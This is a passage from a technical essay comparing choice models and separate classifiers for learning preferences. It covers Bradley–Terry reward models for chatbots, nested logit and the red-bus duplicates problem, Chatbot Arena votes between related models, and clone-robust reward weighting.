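| Separate classifier, randomly sampled rejections | 0.122 | 0.983 | 45.1% |

Krause and Oosterhuis attribute the tie in ranking to the random menus. The tie in probabilities is more surprising, since random alternatives should shrink the differences between a classifier's utilities. But each option here competes with three others, whose strengths partly average out. A rough calculation from the simulation's settings gives a reduction of about a tenth at most, which is too small to matter much.

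The researchers also generated picks with noise that did not follow the Gumbel distribution. With one such distribution, the choice model and the classifier both kept a ranking score of 0.997, but their errors in probabilities rose to 1.49 for the choice model and 1.57 for the classifier. A choice model that assumed the correct noise had an error of 0.35. These errors are for hypothetical choices among all the test items, so they partly measure how badly a model extrapolates from menus of four to much larger ones.

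### When the right order is enough

A reward model for a chatbot may not need accurate probabilities at all. In best-of-N selection, the chatbot writes N answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that this requires only what they call order consistency. If two answers have true utilities $r_1$ and $r_2$ and the model gives them scores $\hat r_1$ and $\hat r_2$, the condition is

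$$(\hat r_1-\hat r_2)(r_1-r_2)>0$$

This holds for every pair of answers with different utilities if the score is a strictly increasing function of the true utility.

Researchers can't observe the true order of two answers, so they rely on labels that are sometimes wrong. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators make fewer mistakes when two answers differ more, and prove that a model that matches nearly all the labels must also order most pairs correctly. If both of the theorem's error allowances are 5%, the model has to match 99.75% of the labels. The theorem then guarantees the right order for only 75% of pairs, minus a further allowance for pairs whose answers differ little. No model could match 99.75% of the labels in Sun and colleagues' experiments, because at least 5% of the labels were random mistakes.

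The next step in the argument leads to separate classifiers. A model that labels the winner "picked" and the loser "not picked" orders the pair correctly. The share of misordered pairs is therefore at most the error rate on winners plus the error rate on losers, and training can reduce these two rates separately.

This bound can be very loose. Suppose annotators make no mistakes and every answer is compared with a random rival. An answer better than 70% of the others wins 70% of its comparisons, so a classifier that isn't given the rival will mislabel it at least 30% of the time. Averaged over all answers, even the best classifier mislabels 25% of rows, so the bound allows up to 50% of pairs to be in the wrong order. But that classifier's scores would order every pair correctly, because they rise with the win rate. The proof that random rivals preserve the order of win rates therefore supports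 the method better than the bound does.

### Tests on chatbot answers

Sun and colleagues tested their argument in over 12,000 training runs. They took prompts from two public datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, and generated answers with six language models: Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without fine-tuning. An existing reward model, used in place of human annotators, compared two random answers to each prompt, and the researchers added mistakes to its choices at a controlled rate.

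They then trained three kinds of small reward model on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each answer. Two were neural networks, one trained with the Bradley–Terry loss and the other as a separate classifier. The third was a classifier made of decision trees, built with LightGBM. The researchers used each model to pick the best of 500 new answers, then scored that answer with the reward model that had supplied the labels.

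The classifiers generally chose better answers than the Bradley–Terry model, and they stayed ahead as the number of comparisons grew from 5,000 to 40,000. The researchers also varied the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38%, a range they consider realistic for human annotators. The Bradley–Terry model did better than the classifiers when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong, but its performance fell more as that share increased.

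Only the comparison between the two neural networks isolates the effect of the loss function. The LightGBM classifier also uses a different learning algorithm, so its results cannot show that separate labels are better than paired ones. Sun and colleagues consider it an advantage of classifiers that they can use software like LightGBM, although decision trees can also learn from pairwise losses.

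A more serious limitation is that a reward model supplied both the labels and the final scores, so a trained model could do well by learning preferences that people do not share. The simulated mistakes also followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so the experiment did not test how well either method works when people choose in some other way. The classifiers' success is more interesting because they beat a model whose assumption about noise was correct.

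The experiments also compared answers to different prompts. These tend to differ more in quality than two answers to the same prompt, which makes the labels more reliable. In an example where the gaps in quality follow a bell curve, doubling their spread raises the share of correct labels from 67% to 78%. Comparisons across prompts improved both the classifiers and the Bradley–Terry model, especially when the answers to each prompt were of similar quality. A reward model used as an annotator can compare any two scores, but a person may find it much harder to decide whether advice about a wine stain is better than a pasta recipe.

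### Numerical rewards instead of picks

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, study a similar decision when every answer has a numerical reward. For one prompt $x$, let $r_j$ be the reward of answer $j$ and $f_j$ the model's prediction. Pointwise regression minimises

$$\sum_j (f_j-r_j)^2$$

Difference regression compares answers to the same prompt and minimises

$$\sum_{j<k}\bigl[(f_j-f_k)-(r_j-r_k)\bigr]^2$$

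The average reward for an answer $a$ to a prompt $x$ is assumed to be $f^*(x,a)+b(x)$. The model can represent $f^*$, but may not be able to represent $b$, which is the same for all answers to a prompt. For example, $b$ would be low if a grader were harsh on every answer to a legal question. Subtracting the rewards of two answers to the same prompt removes $b$. Pointwise regression instead uses the features of the answers to fit $b$, which can give those features the wrong weights however much data the researcher collects.

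Differencing also discards information. If nearly every answer to some prompts has a citation and nearly every answer to the others has none, few pairs of answers to the same prompt differ in whether they have one. The estimate of a citation's value then has a high variance. Pointwise regression can also use differences in reward between prompts, which helps if $b$ is small. Lee, Kim and colleagues prove bounds on the error of each method and show that, for models with a weighted sum of features, neither bound is always smaller.

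A simulation with 200 prompts and eight answers per prompt illustrates the trade-off. The answers fall into two groups, one rarer than the other on each prompt, and answers in the same group are equally good. The table gives the regret of pointwise regression minus that of difference regression, where regret is the reward lost by not choosing the best answer. Positive numbers mean that difference regression did better.

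| Share of answers from the rarer group | No prompt-level term | Term of size 0.5 | Term of size 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.839 | −0.815 | −0.569 |
| 2% | −0.004 | +0.019 | +0.249 |
| 10% | −0.001 | +0.016 | +0.198 |
| 50% | 0.000 | 0.000 | +0.005 |

Differencing fails badly if the two groups never appear together, because it cannot learn which is better. If they appear together even occasionally, it performs almost as well as the other method when differencing is unnecessary, and much better when the prompt-level term is large. The experiments also tested a mixture of the two losses, chosen by cross-validation. The mixture performed about as well as the better method except in the 0% row, where the held-out differences also contained no comparison between the groups.

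For a more realistic test, Lee, Kim and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write 1,000 answers to each. They took the rewards from three existing reward models. They trained linear models on 800 of the prompts, with between 2 and 512 rewarded answers per prompt, and used them to choose the best answer to each of the other 200. With 64 or more answers per prompt, differencing had significantly lower regret for all three reward models. At 512 answers, it cut regret by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. Preference datasets, such as the one for InstructGPT, rarely have so many answers per prompt.

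These results do not carry over directly to picks, because each menu always has exactly one pick. A harsh grader lowers every reward for a prompt, but mood or difficulty cannot change the number of picks. Picks therefore lack both the prompt-level term that harms pointwise regression and the information about reward levels that sometimes helps it. Lee, Kim and colleagues leave the Bradley–Terry model with its logistic loss for future work.

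One small test used a logistic pairwise loss to train a model that guided a search for solutions to competition mathematics problems. With a linear model, the search solved 16 of 100 problems, compared with 15 when the model was trained by pointwise regression. With a neural network, it solved 13, compared with 10. These differences, from one search run each, are too small to show which loss is better. The test also did not include a picked/not-picked classifier, since the pointwise method predicted numerical values.

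### Softmax and binary losses in recommender systems

Many recommender systems predict the next item a person will use from the items they used before. Researchers often report that the softmax works better than a binary loss for this task. *Batch Size or Negatives?*, a 2026 paper on training recommenders with limited memory, cites a comparison of two such systems, BERT4Rec and SASRec. BERT4Rec had appeared to be better, and researchers credited its neural network. Klenitskiy and Vasilev showed that much of the advantage came from the loss, because BERT4Rec used a softmax over the whole catalogue while SASRec used a binary loss with one randomly sampled rejection. *Barlow Twins for Sequential Recommendation* (2025) also reports that giving SASRec a full softmax substantially improves its accuracy but requires computation that grows with the catalogue.

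Those comparisons change both the loss and the number of alternatives, since a full softmax compares the chosen item with every other item in the catalogue. Users also didn't look through thousands of items before choosing one. The softmax here predicts which item comes next, and it partly learns which items the system tends to show.

*NDCG-Consistent Softmax Approximation with Accelerated Convergence* (2025) provides a closer comparison, in which both the softmax and the binary loss use sampled rivals. The table gives ranking scores for the top ten items on three public datasets. It includes WRMF, an older method that uses squared error to fit a separate yes/no target for every person-item pair.

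| Loss | MovieLens | Electronics | Steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, sampled rejections | 0.223 | 0.0126 | 0.0532 |
| Softmax, sampled rivals | 0.238 | 0.0152 | 0.0549 |
| WRMF | 0.280 | 0.0178 | 0.0544 |

The softmax beat the binary loss by 7%, 21% and 3%. But WRMF beat both on two of the datasets, even though it has no normaliser and treats each item separately. WRMF also uses a different training algorithm, so we can't tell from the table exactly why it did well, but its results show that a loss without competition between items can still rank them well. Similarly, in Krause and Oosterhuis's simulation, replacing random rejections with options the person had actually seen improved the classifier. Switching from that classifier to a choice model then brought no further improvement.

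### Travel choices and families of models

*Comparing hundreds of machine learning and discrete choice models for travel demand* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2023) is the largest comparison on human choices, but one of the least informative about loss functions. It reports 6,970 experiments with 105 models from 12 families, using travel surveys from the United States, London and Singapore. The models predicted how people travelled, why they made a trip and how many cars they owned. On average, neural networks were right 57.8% of the time and choice models, which ranked seventh among the families, 54.4%.

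These families differ in their features, flexibility and protection against overfitting, and they do not correspond exactly to choice models and separate classifiers. For example, Wang, Mo and colleagues count logistic regression in the software package Weka among the generalised linear models, although it uses a softmax when there are several outcomes, as their standard choice model does. It predicted 73.4% of London travel choices correctly, and the choice model predicted 69.2%. The two models have essentially the same likelihood, but their accuracy differed by more than the average gap between neural networks and choice models.

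Mixed logit, a choice model that lets people have different utilities, had the lowest average of the three choice models, 52.6%. But this average isn't directly comparable with the other two, because mixed logit was so slow to train that the researchers ran it only on samples of 1,000, while the other models also had samples of 10,000 and 100,000. On samples of 1,000, the standard choice model scored almost the same, 52.7%.

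To summarise their comparisons, Wang, Mo and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model that treated each prediction model as a competitor. A model's family explained little about which model won. Adding the dataset, sample size and type of prediction raised the pseudo-$R^2$, a measure of fit, from 0.07 to 0.43. They also analysed 136 experiments from 35 earlier studies, where machine learning had a larger advantage than in their own experiments. They suggest that publication bias may explain the difference, because researchers and journals may prefer results in which a new method wins.

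The main score was the hit rate, the share of cases in which the person chose the option with the highest predicted probability. In the American survey, 45.3% of trips were by car, so always predicting "car" would score about 45%. The standard choice model scored 46.6%. A transport planner who wants to know how many people will take the bus needs accurate probabilities, including for options that are rarely the most likely. Wang, Mo and colleagues also compared the probabilities predicted by neural networks and choice models, and neural networks usually had the best scores.

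### Why the results differ

The table compares the designs of the main experiments.

| Experiment | What changed | Data | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krause and colleagues | Loss and source of rejections | Human picks, unequal rivals | Choice model |
| Krause and Oosterhuis | Loss and source of rejections | Simulated picks, random rivals | Tie, if the classifier uses the options shown |
| Sun and colleagues | Loss, and in one case the learning algorithm | Simulated picks, random pairs | Usually the classifier |
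| Lee, Kim and colleagues | Pointwise or difference loss | Numerical rewards | Depends on the data |
| Wang, Mo and colleagues | Whole model family | Human travel choices | Usually machine learning |

The choice model outperformed the classifier in the first comparison and only tied with it in the second because of how the researchers formed the menus. The experiments on chatbot answers are limited for the same reason, since Sun's team drew both answers in a pair at random from the same language model, the most favourable case for a classifier. A company that compares a new chatbot's answers with those of a much stronger one would create the unequal rivals that led to the classifier's errors in the study of courses.

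Random pairs explain why the classifier could match the Bradley–Terry model, but not why it won when the labels were noisy. A possible reason appears when the two losses are written in the same terms. Let $d$ be the winner's score minus the loser's, and let $s$ be the average of the two scores. The Bradley–Terry loss is $\log(1+e^{-d})$, and the classifier's loss works out as

$$\log\bigl(1+2e^{-d/2}\cosh s+e^{-d}\bigr)$$

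Here $\cosh s=(e^s+e^{-s})/2$, which is smallest when $s$ is zero. Both losses fall as the winner's lead grows, but the classifier's loss also includes a penalty when the average score moves away from zero. BCO's reference point reduces this penalty.

This penalty can change what the model learns about answers. Suppose people prefer longer answers, and some prompts lead to longer answers than others. A weight on length raises every score on those prompts, so the penalty pushes that weight down. If preferences are weak, the features are uncorrelated, and length varies as much between prompts as within them, a linear classifier gives length half the weight that a Bradley–Terry model would. The classifier does not reduce the weight of a feature that varies only within prompts.

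That reduction is an error when the labels are clean, but when they are noisy, the Bradley–Terry estimate of the weight is unreliable, and shrinking it can remove more error than it adds. This would fit the finding that the classifiers did better except when few labels were wrong, although Sun's team did not test the explanation. It may also help explain why the binary loss did well on real text in Ma and Collins's smallest network.

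A more flexible model can avoid the penalty without reducing the weight on length, because it can learn a separate adjustment for each type of prompt that brings the average score back to zero. The difference between the losses should therefore shrink as the network and the dataset grow. But even a more flexible model cannot correct for differences in the strength of the rivals that responses to the same prompt were compared against.

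The comparison also depends on how the scores are used. Best-of-500 selection ignores the size of the gaps between scores, so shrinking them does not worsen a classifier's result. Reinforcement learning is more sensitive to the size of the gaps. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot. Under the usual form of that penalty, with a strength of 1, the ideal result multiplies the odds between two answers by the exponential of their difference in reward. A true difference of 3 multiplies the odds by 20. If a classifier shrinks the difference to 1.83, as in the earlier example with random rivals, the odds are multiplied by only 6. Changing the strength of the penalty would not fully compensate, because the classifier does not shrink all differences by the same factor.

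## When two options are nearly the same

Choice models and separate classifiers usually score each option independently of the others, so neither can account for two options being almost interchangeable. The experiments above did not test this weakness. Chatbot answers are often almost interchangeable because developers draw many of them from the same model.

### The red bus and the blue bus

The economist Gérard Debreu pointed out the problem in 1960, in a review of Luce's book. He imagined a choice between a recording of a Debussy quartet and two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony under different conductors. Later writers used transport instead. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus with the same route, timetable and fare. Drivers have no new reason to switch, so a sensible forecast is 50% for the car and 25% for each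 bus.

The Luce rule predicts that a third of commuters will choose each option. The car and the red bus are equally popular, so they have equal weights, and the blue bus has the same weight as the red one because commuters don't care about the colour. The model therefore predicts that adding a bus that differs only in colour would make a third of drivers give up driving.

Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) call this the duplicates problem. No choice of weights solves it. Weights of 2 for the car and 1 for each bus reproduce the 50/25/25 split, but they give the car 67% against a single bus. If a dataset contains equal numbers of menus with one bus and with two, the best-fitting Luce model predicts 59% for the car against one bus and 41% against two, when the correct share is 50% in both cases.

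Separate classifiers make the same error. If a researcher trains them on the three possible pairs, each option wins half its comparisons, so every classifier outputs 0.5. Dividing each output by the total for the full menu then gives each option a third, because rescaled classifiers are a Luce rule. Classifiers trained on the full menu would learn the correct shares, 0.5 for the car and 0.25 for each bus, but rescaling those shares for a choice between the car and one bus would give the car 0.67 instead of 0.5.

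The same thing can happen with chatbot answers. Suppose the wine-stain menu also includes A′, which repeats A's advice in other words and has the same utility. Under the Luce rule, the share of people who pick B, the dry cleaner, falls from 24.5% to 14.7%, even though nobody who preferred B has a reason to switch.

### Errors that two options share

McFadden's derivation of the Luce rule assumes independent errors, but two buses share many unmeasured features. *Nested logit models*, a set of lecture slides from the Swiss university EPFL, lists fare, comfort, convenience and headway (the time between buses) among them. A commuter who finds the red bus uncomfortable will find the blue one uncomfortable too, so the errors are correlated.

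If the errors are independent, each commuter's error for the second bus is drawn separately, so adding that bus raises the chance that the commuter prefers a bus to the car. If the two buses have identical errors, adding the second leaves that chance unchanged.

The nested logit allows for this by putting similar options into groups, or nests. *Chapter 8 Nested Logit Model*, from a course on how people choose their mode of travel, derives it by splitting the error into one part for the option and another that the whole group shares. For a nest $G$ and a single option outside it, the car, the model is

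$$P(G)=\frac{\exp(\lambda I)}{\exp(\lambda I)+\exp(u_{\text{car}})},\qquad I=\log\sum_{j\in G}\exp(u_j/\lambda)$$

and the probability of picking option $i$, given that the person picks something from the nest, is

$$P(i\mid G)=\frac{\exp(u_i/\lambda)}{\sum_{j\in G}\exp(u_j/\lambda)}$$

The parameter $\lambda$, called the dissimilarity, lies between 0 and 1. The correlation between the errors of two options in the nest is $1-\lambda^2$. At $\lambda=1$ the errors are independent and the model is the Luce rule. The quantity $\lambda I$ acts as the utility of the nest as a whole. If the nest has one bus, $\lambda I$ is just that bus's utility. If it has two buses with utilities of 0, then $\exp(\lambda I)=2^\lambda$. With the car's utility also at 0, the two buses together get a share of

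$$\frac{2^\lambda}{1+2^\lambda}$$

| Dissimilarity λ | Correlation of the buses' errors | Both buses together | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.627 | 0.373 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.586 | 0.414 |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.543 | 0.457 |
| approaching 0 | approaching 1 | approaching 0.5 | approaching 0.5 |

The share approaches the sensible answer only as the buses become perfect copies. Even a correlation of 0.75 corrects only about half of the Luce rule's error.

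IIA still holds within a nest, since the odds between the two buses do not depend on whether the car is available. It fails across nests, since adding the blue bus changes the odds of the car against the red bus from $1:1$ to $2^{1-\lambda}:1$. A researcher can estimate $\lambda$ from choices on menus with different options, but normally has to decide beforehand which options belong in the same nest. Grouping the options is easy for buses but harder for thousands of new answers.

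### When people compare near-copies directly

The nested logit also makes a prediction about pairs. If both options on a menu of two come from the same nest, the probability that $i$ beats $j$ is

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\sigma\left(\frac{u_i-u_j}{\lambda}\right)$$

Dividing by a number below 1 enlarges the difference in utility, so choices between near-copies are more lopsided than we would expect from their utilities. This happens because the error they share cancels when a person compares them. If the red bus is a minute faster than the blue one and otherwise identical, nearly everyone who notices will take it, even though the minute hardly affects anyone's choice between a bus and a car.

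If the red bus has a utility of 0.1, the blue bus and the car each have a utility of 0, and $\lambda=0.1$, then the red bus beats the blue bus 73% of the time, and the blue bus and the car split evenly. The Bradley–Terry model multiplies the odds along this chain and predicts that the red bus will also beat the car 73% of the time, but the actual rate is only 52%. Near-duplicates can therefore cause errors even when people never see more than two options.

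Psychologists found this pattern in the 1960s. In a 1969 experiment by Amos Tversky and Edward Russo, people compared rectangles of different sizes. He and Natenzon (2024) use this experiment to illustrate a measure of how hard it is to compare two options. The moderate utility model that He and Natenzon (2023) study divides the difference in utility by a distance between the options, so a small difference can still be decisive if the options are close together. Earlier models of choice between two options, including Luce's, left this distance out.

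A researcher who has only pairwise comparisons usually cannot tell whether people favor an option because its utility is much higher or because it is slightly better than a similar option. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a model in which the errors follow a joint normal distribution. With three or more options, any set of average utilities and correlations has infinitely many alternatives that give the same choice probabilities for every pair. In the simplest case, a car and two buses are equally attractive, and every pair splits 50/50 whether the buses are identical or have nothing in common.

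Asking people to pick the best of three solves the problem. In this example, if the three options have equally variable errors, a car share of one third indicates independent errors, while a share close to one half indicates near-duplicates. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that picks from menus of three determine all the average utilities and correlations, apart from the zero point, the unit of utility and any error common to every option. They also give an efficient method for estimating these averages and correlations.

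### Related models in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena's leaderboard is a good place to test the second prediction because AI companies keep releasing near-copies of their own models. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million votes on 129 models from April 2023 to August 2024. They got around the limits of pairwise data by classifying each pair of models before looking at the votes. They classified pairs as versions of one model, different sizes from one generation, different generations from one lab, or unrelated.

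They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model with one extra multiplier $k$ for each kind of relation:

$$\log\frac{P(i\text{ beats }j)}{P(j\text{ beats }i)}=k\,(u_i-u_j)$$

Unrelated pairs have $k=1$ by definition. A larger $k$ means votes are more decisive than the models' scores imply. For two models in the same nest of a nested logit, $k$ equals $1/\lambda$.

The researchers also ran a simpler check that didn't involve fitting a multiplier. For each pair of models that had faced the same opponents, they compared the log-odds from direct votes between the two models with the log-odds implied by the models' results against those opponents. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the two values should agree on average, so a line fitted to the points for all pairs should have a slope of 1.

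| Relation | Example | Multiplier (95% interval) | Slope of direct on indirect log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions | GPT-4 from March and June 2023 | 1.37 (1.20 to 1.76) | 1.28 |
| Sizes | Llama 3 8B and 70B | 1.26 (1.14 to 1.34) | 1.23 |
| Same lab | Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.19) | 1.10 |
| Unrelated | GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B | 1 | 0.99 |

Both measures are higher for more closely related models, as the theory predicts. The differences in win rates are modest. A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. If unrelated models have uncorrelated errors, the three multipliers correspond to correlations of 0.47, 0.37 and 0.20.

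The main analysis dropped ties, which matters because related models tie more often. Voters called a tie in 44% of comparisons between versions and 35% of those between unrelated models. When Bakshi and colleagues kept the ties and used Davidson's model, the multiplier for versions fell to 1.21, while the other two hardly changed. So when people compare near-copies, they seem either to see no difference and call a tie, or to see one and mostly agree about which answer is better.

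Timing does not seem to explain the result, although a new model tends to face its predecessor soon after launch, when voters and opponents may differ from those later on. Giving every model a separate score for each week left the multipliers almost unchanged, and unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99. A smaller set of 2025 votes on newer models gave multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. Together these differed clearly from 1, but the individual estimates were imprecise.

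The researchers also measured how alike the models' answers were. Similar wording and formatting predicted decisive votes better than similar meaning did. In the 2025 data, similarity of wording accounted for nearly all of the effect of two models being related, but in the 2024 data, whether the models were related still mattered after controlling for similarity of wording. These are correlations, so they do not show that making two answers look more alike would make votes between them more decisive. Voters with different tastes could also produce the pattern if related models appeal to the same people.

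### What changes on the leaderboard

Correcting for the effect barely changes the rankings. In the 2024 data, scores moved by an average of 2.2 points on the Elo scale that leaderboards use, and by at most 8. No two closely related models swapped places. About 89% of the votes compared unrelated models, so those votes largely determine the scores.

The effect matters more to a company testing whether its new version beats the old one. On votes not used for fitting, the log-odds between related models were about 9% larger than plain Bradley–Terry scores predicted. The multipliers removed roughly half of this error. The corrected model also predicted votes better overall, but mostly because it allowed related models to tie more often.

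It is less clear that a company could reuse the multipliers for future models. When Bakshi and colleagues estimated them on the 2024 votes and applied them unchanged to the 2025 models, the improvement in predicting winners was too small to distinguish from zero. Collecting direct votes between the old and new versions is safer. In the researchers' simulations, about 260 decisive direct votes were enough to estimate the win rate to within about 3 percentage points. Estimates from votes against other models had a bias of about 2.5 points, no matter how many votes the company collected.

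### Adding a near-copy to the menu

Arena shows only two answers at a time, so its votes cannot show whether a near-copy takes votes mainly from the option it resembles. To test this, Bakshi and colleagues had eight language models answer 200 prompts from Arena. Four other models (DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-4.1 nano, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) judged the answers in sets of two and three, making a total of 138,400 judgments.

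Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be answers from two related models and $T$ an answer from an unrelated one. The researchers compared the menu of all three with a menu in which another unrelated answer, $U$, replaced $S_2$. They chose $U$ from a model about as strong as the one it replaced, because some judges favour an answer's position on the menu, and this can shift the odds when the third answer changes in strength. The effect is

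$$\delta=\log\frac{P(T,\{S_1,S_2,T\})}{P(S_1,\{S_1,S_2,T\})}-\log\frac{P(T,\{S_1,U,T\})}{P(S_1,\{S_1,U,T\})}$$

Under IIA, $\delta$ is zero. If all the answers were equally attractive and $S_1$ and $S_2$ were perfect duplicates, $\delta$ would be $\log 2$, or about 0.69. $\delta$ averaged +0.10 over the four judges (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16), which is in the direction of the red-bus prediction but only about a seventh of the shift for perfect duplicates.

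Much of this shift may come from pooling different prompts. Suppose two related models are good at code and bad at essays. Each has a weight of 3 on code and 1/3 on essays, while the outsider has a weight of 1 on both. If half the prompts are of each kind and only one related model is offered alongside the outsider, each gets half the votes. When both related models are offered, the outsider gets 37% of the votes and each related model gets 31%. The outsider's odds against either model rise from 1 to 1.18, even though IIA holds exactly on every prompt.

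When the researchers compared odds within prompts, the average shift fell to +0.03, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.09. The shift was clearly positive for GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2, but not for the other two judges. The related models tended to do well on the same prompts, as the explanation requires. Comparing within prompts matters for reward models because they compare answers to one prompt at a time.

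The evidence from people is weaker still. In the PRISM dataset, 1,396 people rated two to four chatbot answers on one screen, and Bakshi and colleagues treated the highest-rated answer as the pick. After allowing for each model's average, ratings of two versions of a model had a correlation of 0.50, compared with 0.14 for unrelated models, which supports the idea of shared errors. But the picks shifted clearly towards the unrelated model only when the related models were Claude 2.0 and 2.1. They did not shift clearly for versions as a group, for different sizes or for other models from the same lab.

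Bakshi and colleagues are cautious about what their results imply for reward models. Arena gives a chatbot one score across all prompts, while a reward model scores a particular answer to a particular prompt. Two answers from the same chatbot are also near-copies, so a reward model might exaggerate the difference in quality between them. A single $\beta$ in DPO would then be wrong for some pairs. The researchers tested this on 177,467 human comparisons of summaries and estimated a multiplier of 1.17 for two summaries from the same model. They consider the test inconclusive because the effect disappeared in the training portion of the data and votes became less decisive as summaries became more similar, which is the opposite of the Arena pattern.

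### How duplicates can reward the less popular answer

Duplicates on larger menus can cause a more serious error, in which the reward model gives a higher score to the answer that most people like less. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) first raised this concern in 2023 in *RLHF and IIA*, a study of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method of training a chatbot with a reward model.

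Suppose 60% of people prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, and each person is indifferent between answers of the length they prefer. A menu contains two short answers and one long one. The people who prefer short answers split evenly between the two, so each short answer is chosen 30% of the time and the long one 40%. The Luce rule then gives the long answer a utility $\log(4/3)$, or 0.29, above each short one. A chatbot trained to maximise this utility would write long answers, although most people prefer short ones. A separate classifier would also score the long answer highest, because it has the highest win rate.

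The problem gets worse as the chatbot improves, because it fills the menu with popular answers that compete with one another. Xu and colleagues prove a result which implies that, if each answer on a menu of three is of the popular kind with probability $q$, the unpopular kind gets the higher score whenever fewer than a fraction $(1+q)/3$ of people prefer the popular kind. If the chatbot already writes the popular kind 90% of the time, the unpopular kind scores higher even when 63% of people prefer the popular kind.

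Xu and colleagues also produced the error in a trained reward model. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, then had GPT-4 imitate annotators who wanted either a concise answer or an informative one. The simulated annotators picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, whether the menu had one GPT-4 answer or three alongside a single GPT-3.5 answer. After training on menus of two, the reward model chose the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. In menus of four, the three GPT-4 answers split their 70% and averaged about 23% each, less than the 30% for the GPT-3.5 answer. After training on these menus, the reward model tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher, and its accuracy fell below 50%.

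The experiment used one prompt, and the researchers deliberately put three similar answers on every large menu. It therefore shows that the error can happen, but not how often. Standard reward models avoid this form of the error because they train on pairs. In the example with short and long answers, a short answer would win 60% of direct comparisons with a long one.

Xu and colleagues suggest converting a pick from a larger menu into several pairwise results, but warn that this may have its own flaws. It would not help in their example. If the picked answer is recorded as beating each of the others, the long answer beats a given short answer in 40% of menus and loses to it in 30%, which gives the same misleading odds. Full rankings contain the missing information. People who like short answers would rank both above the long one, so splitting everyone's rankings into pairs gives a short answer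 its correct 60% against the long one. Fitting the Plackett–Luce model to the same rankings gives 67%, which correctly puts the short answer ahead but overstates its share, because that model also relies on IIA.

### Making reward models robust to copies

Duplicates can still cause problems when training on pairs. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) show that adding a copy of one answer to a dataset can change which of the other answers scores highest. In their example, three groups of people have different preferences among options $a$, $b$ and $c$. Each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities, and every pair of options appears equally often. The table shows how often each option wins, with a comparison against itself counted as 50%.

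| Option | Against a | Against b | Against c | Average | Average after adding a copy of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 64% | 45% | 53% | 51% |
| b | 36% | 50% | 64% | 50% | 53% |
| c | 55% | 36% | 50% | 47% | 48% |

Option $b$ usually beats $c$, so adding a second copy of $c$ raises $b$'s average win rate. Option $a$ usually loses to $c$, so the copy lowers $a$'s average. When every pair is equally common, a Bradley–Terry model with the usual penalty on large utilities ranks options by their average win rate, so the top score moves from $a$ to $b$ even though nobody's preferences have changed.

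The Bradley–Terry model's results depend on which opponents each option faces, as those of separate classifiers do, but for a different reason. If everyone had the same utilities, the model could correct for each opponent's strength, and a copy of $c$ would not change the order of the others. Here $a$ usually beats $b$, $b$ usually beats $c$, and $c$ usually beats $a$, so no single set of utilities fits the data. The best fit depends on how often each comparison appears.

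A developer can merge exact copies before training. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) identifies near-copies as the harder case, because language models often give the same answer in slightly different words. Procaccia and colleagues therefore require that, for any chosen limit on how much the learned scores may change, adding a close enough copy of an answer keeps the change within that limit. They prove that the standard method does not meet this requirement and propose one that does.

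Their method gives each answer $x$ a weight $w(x)$ and multiplies the loss for a comparison of $x$ with $y$ by $w(x)w(y)$. To calculate the weights, a developer represents every possible answer as a point in space. An answer's weight is the fraction of that space that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset. Two near-copies split one region, so together they count about as much as a single answer would. In the example above, $c$ and its copy would each get half of $c$'s original weight, and $a$ would keep the top score.

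Procaccia and colleagues tried both methods on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o mini. The same model simulated the annotators, who differed in how much they wanted to read about food, art or romance. With the standard method, romance got the highest average reward in the original dataset, but art did after the researchers added near-copies. With the weighted method, the average rewards hardly changed. The test covered a single prompt, and the researchers note that it does not show how common harmful duplicates are in real datasets.

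The weights also depend on the measure of distance. An unusual answer gets a large weight because it has few neighbours, even if hardly any chatbot would write it. The proof assumes that answers close together have similar value to every person, which may not be true of text. "Use bleach" and "never use bleach" share most of their words, so a measure could place them close together even though they give opposite advice.

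## When people differ or the menu changes their preferences

In the example of short and long answers, the Luce rule favoured the less popular kind because two groups of people wanted different things. Differences between people can break IIA even if every individual obeys it. Suppose half of a population gives answer A a weight of 9 and answer B a weight of 1, and the other half reverses these weights. Each group picks its favourite 90% of the time, so the population splits 50/50. The table shows what happens when the menu also includes A′, a copy of A with the same weights.

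| | A | A′ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group that likes A | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Group that likes B | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| Whole population | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Luce rule fitted to the 50/50 split | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Within each group, the odds of A against B are still 9 to 1 or 1 to 9. In the whole population, B goes from being picked as often as A to being picked 1.54 times as often, because most of the picks for A′ would otherwise have gone to A.

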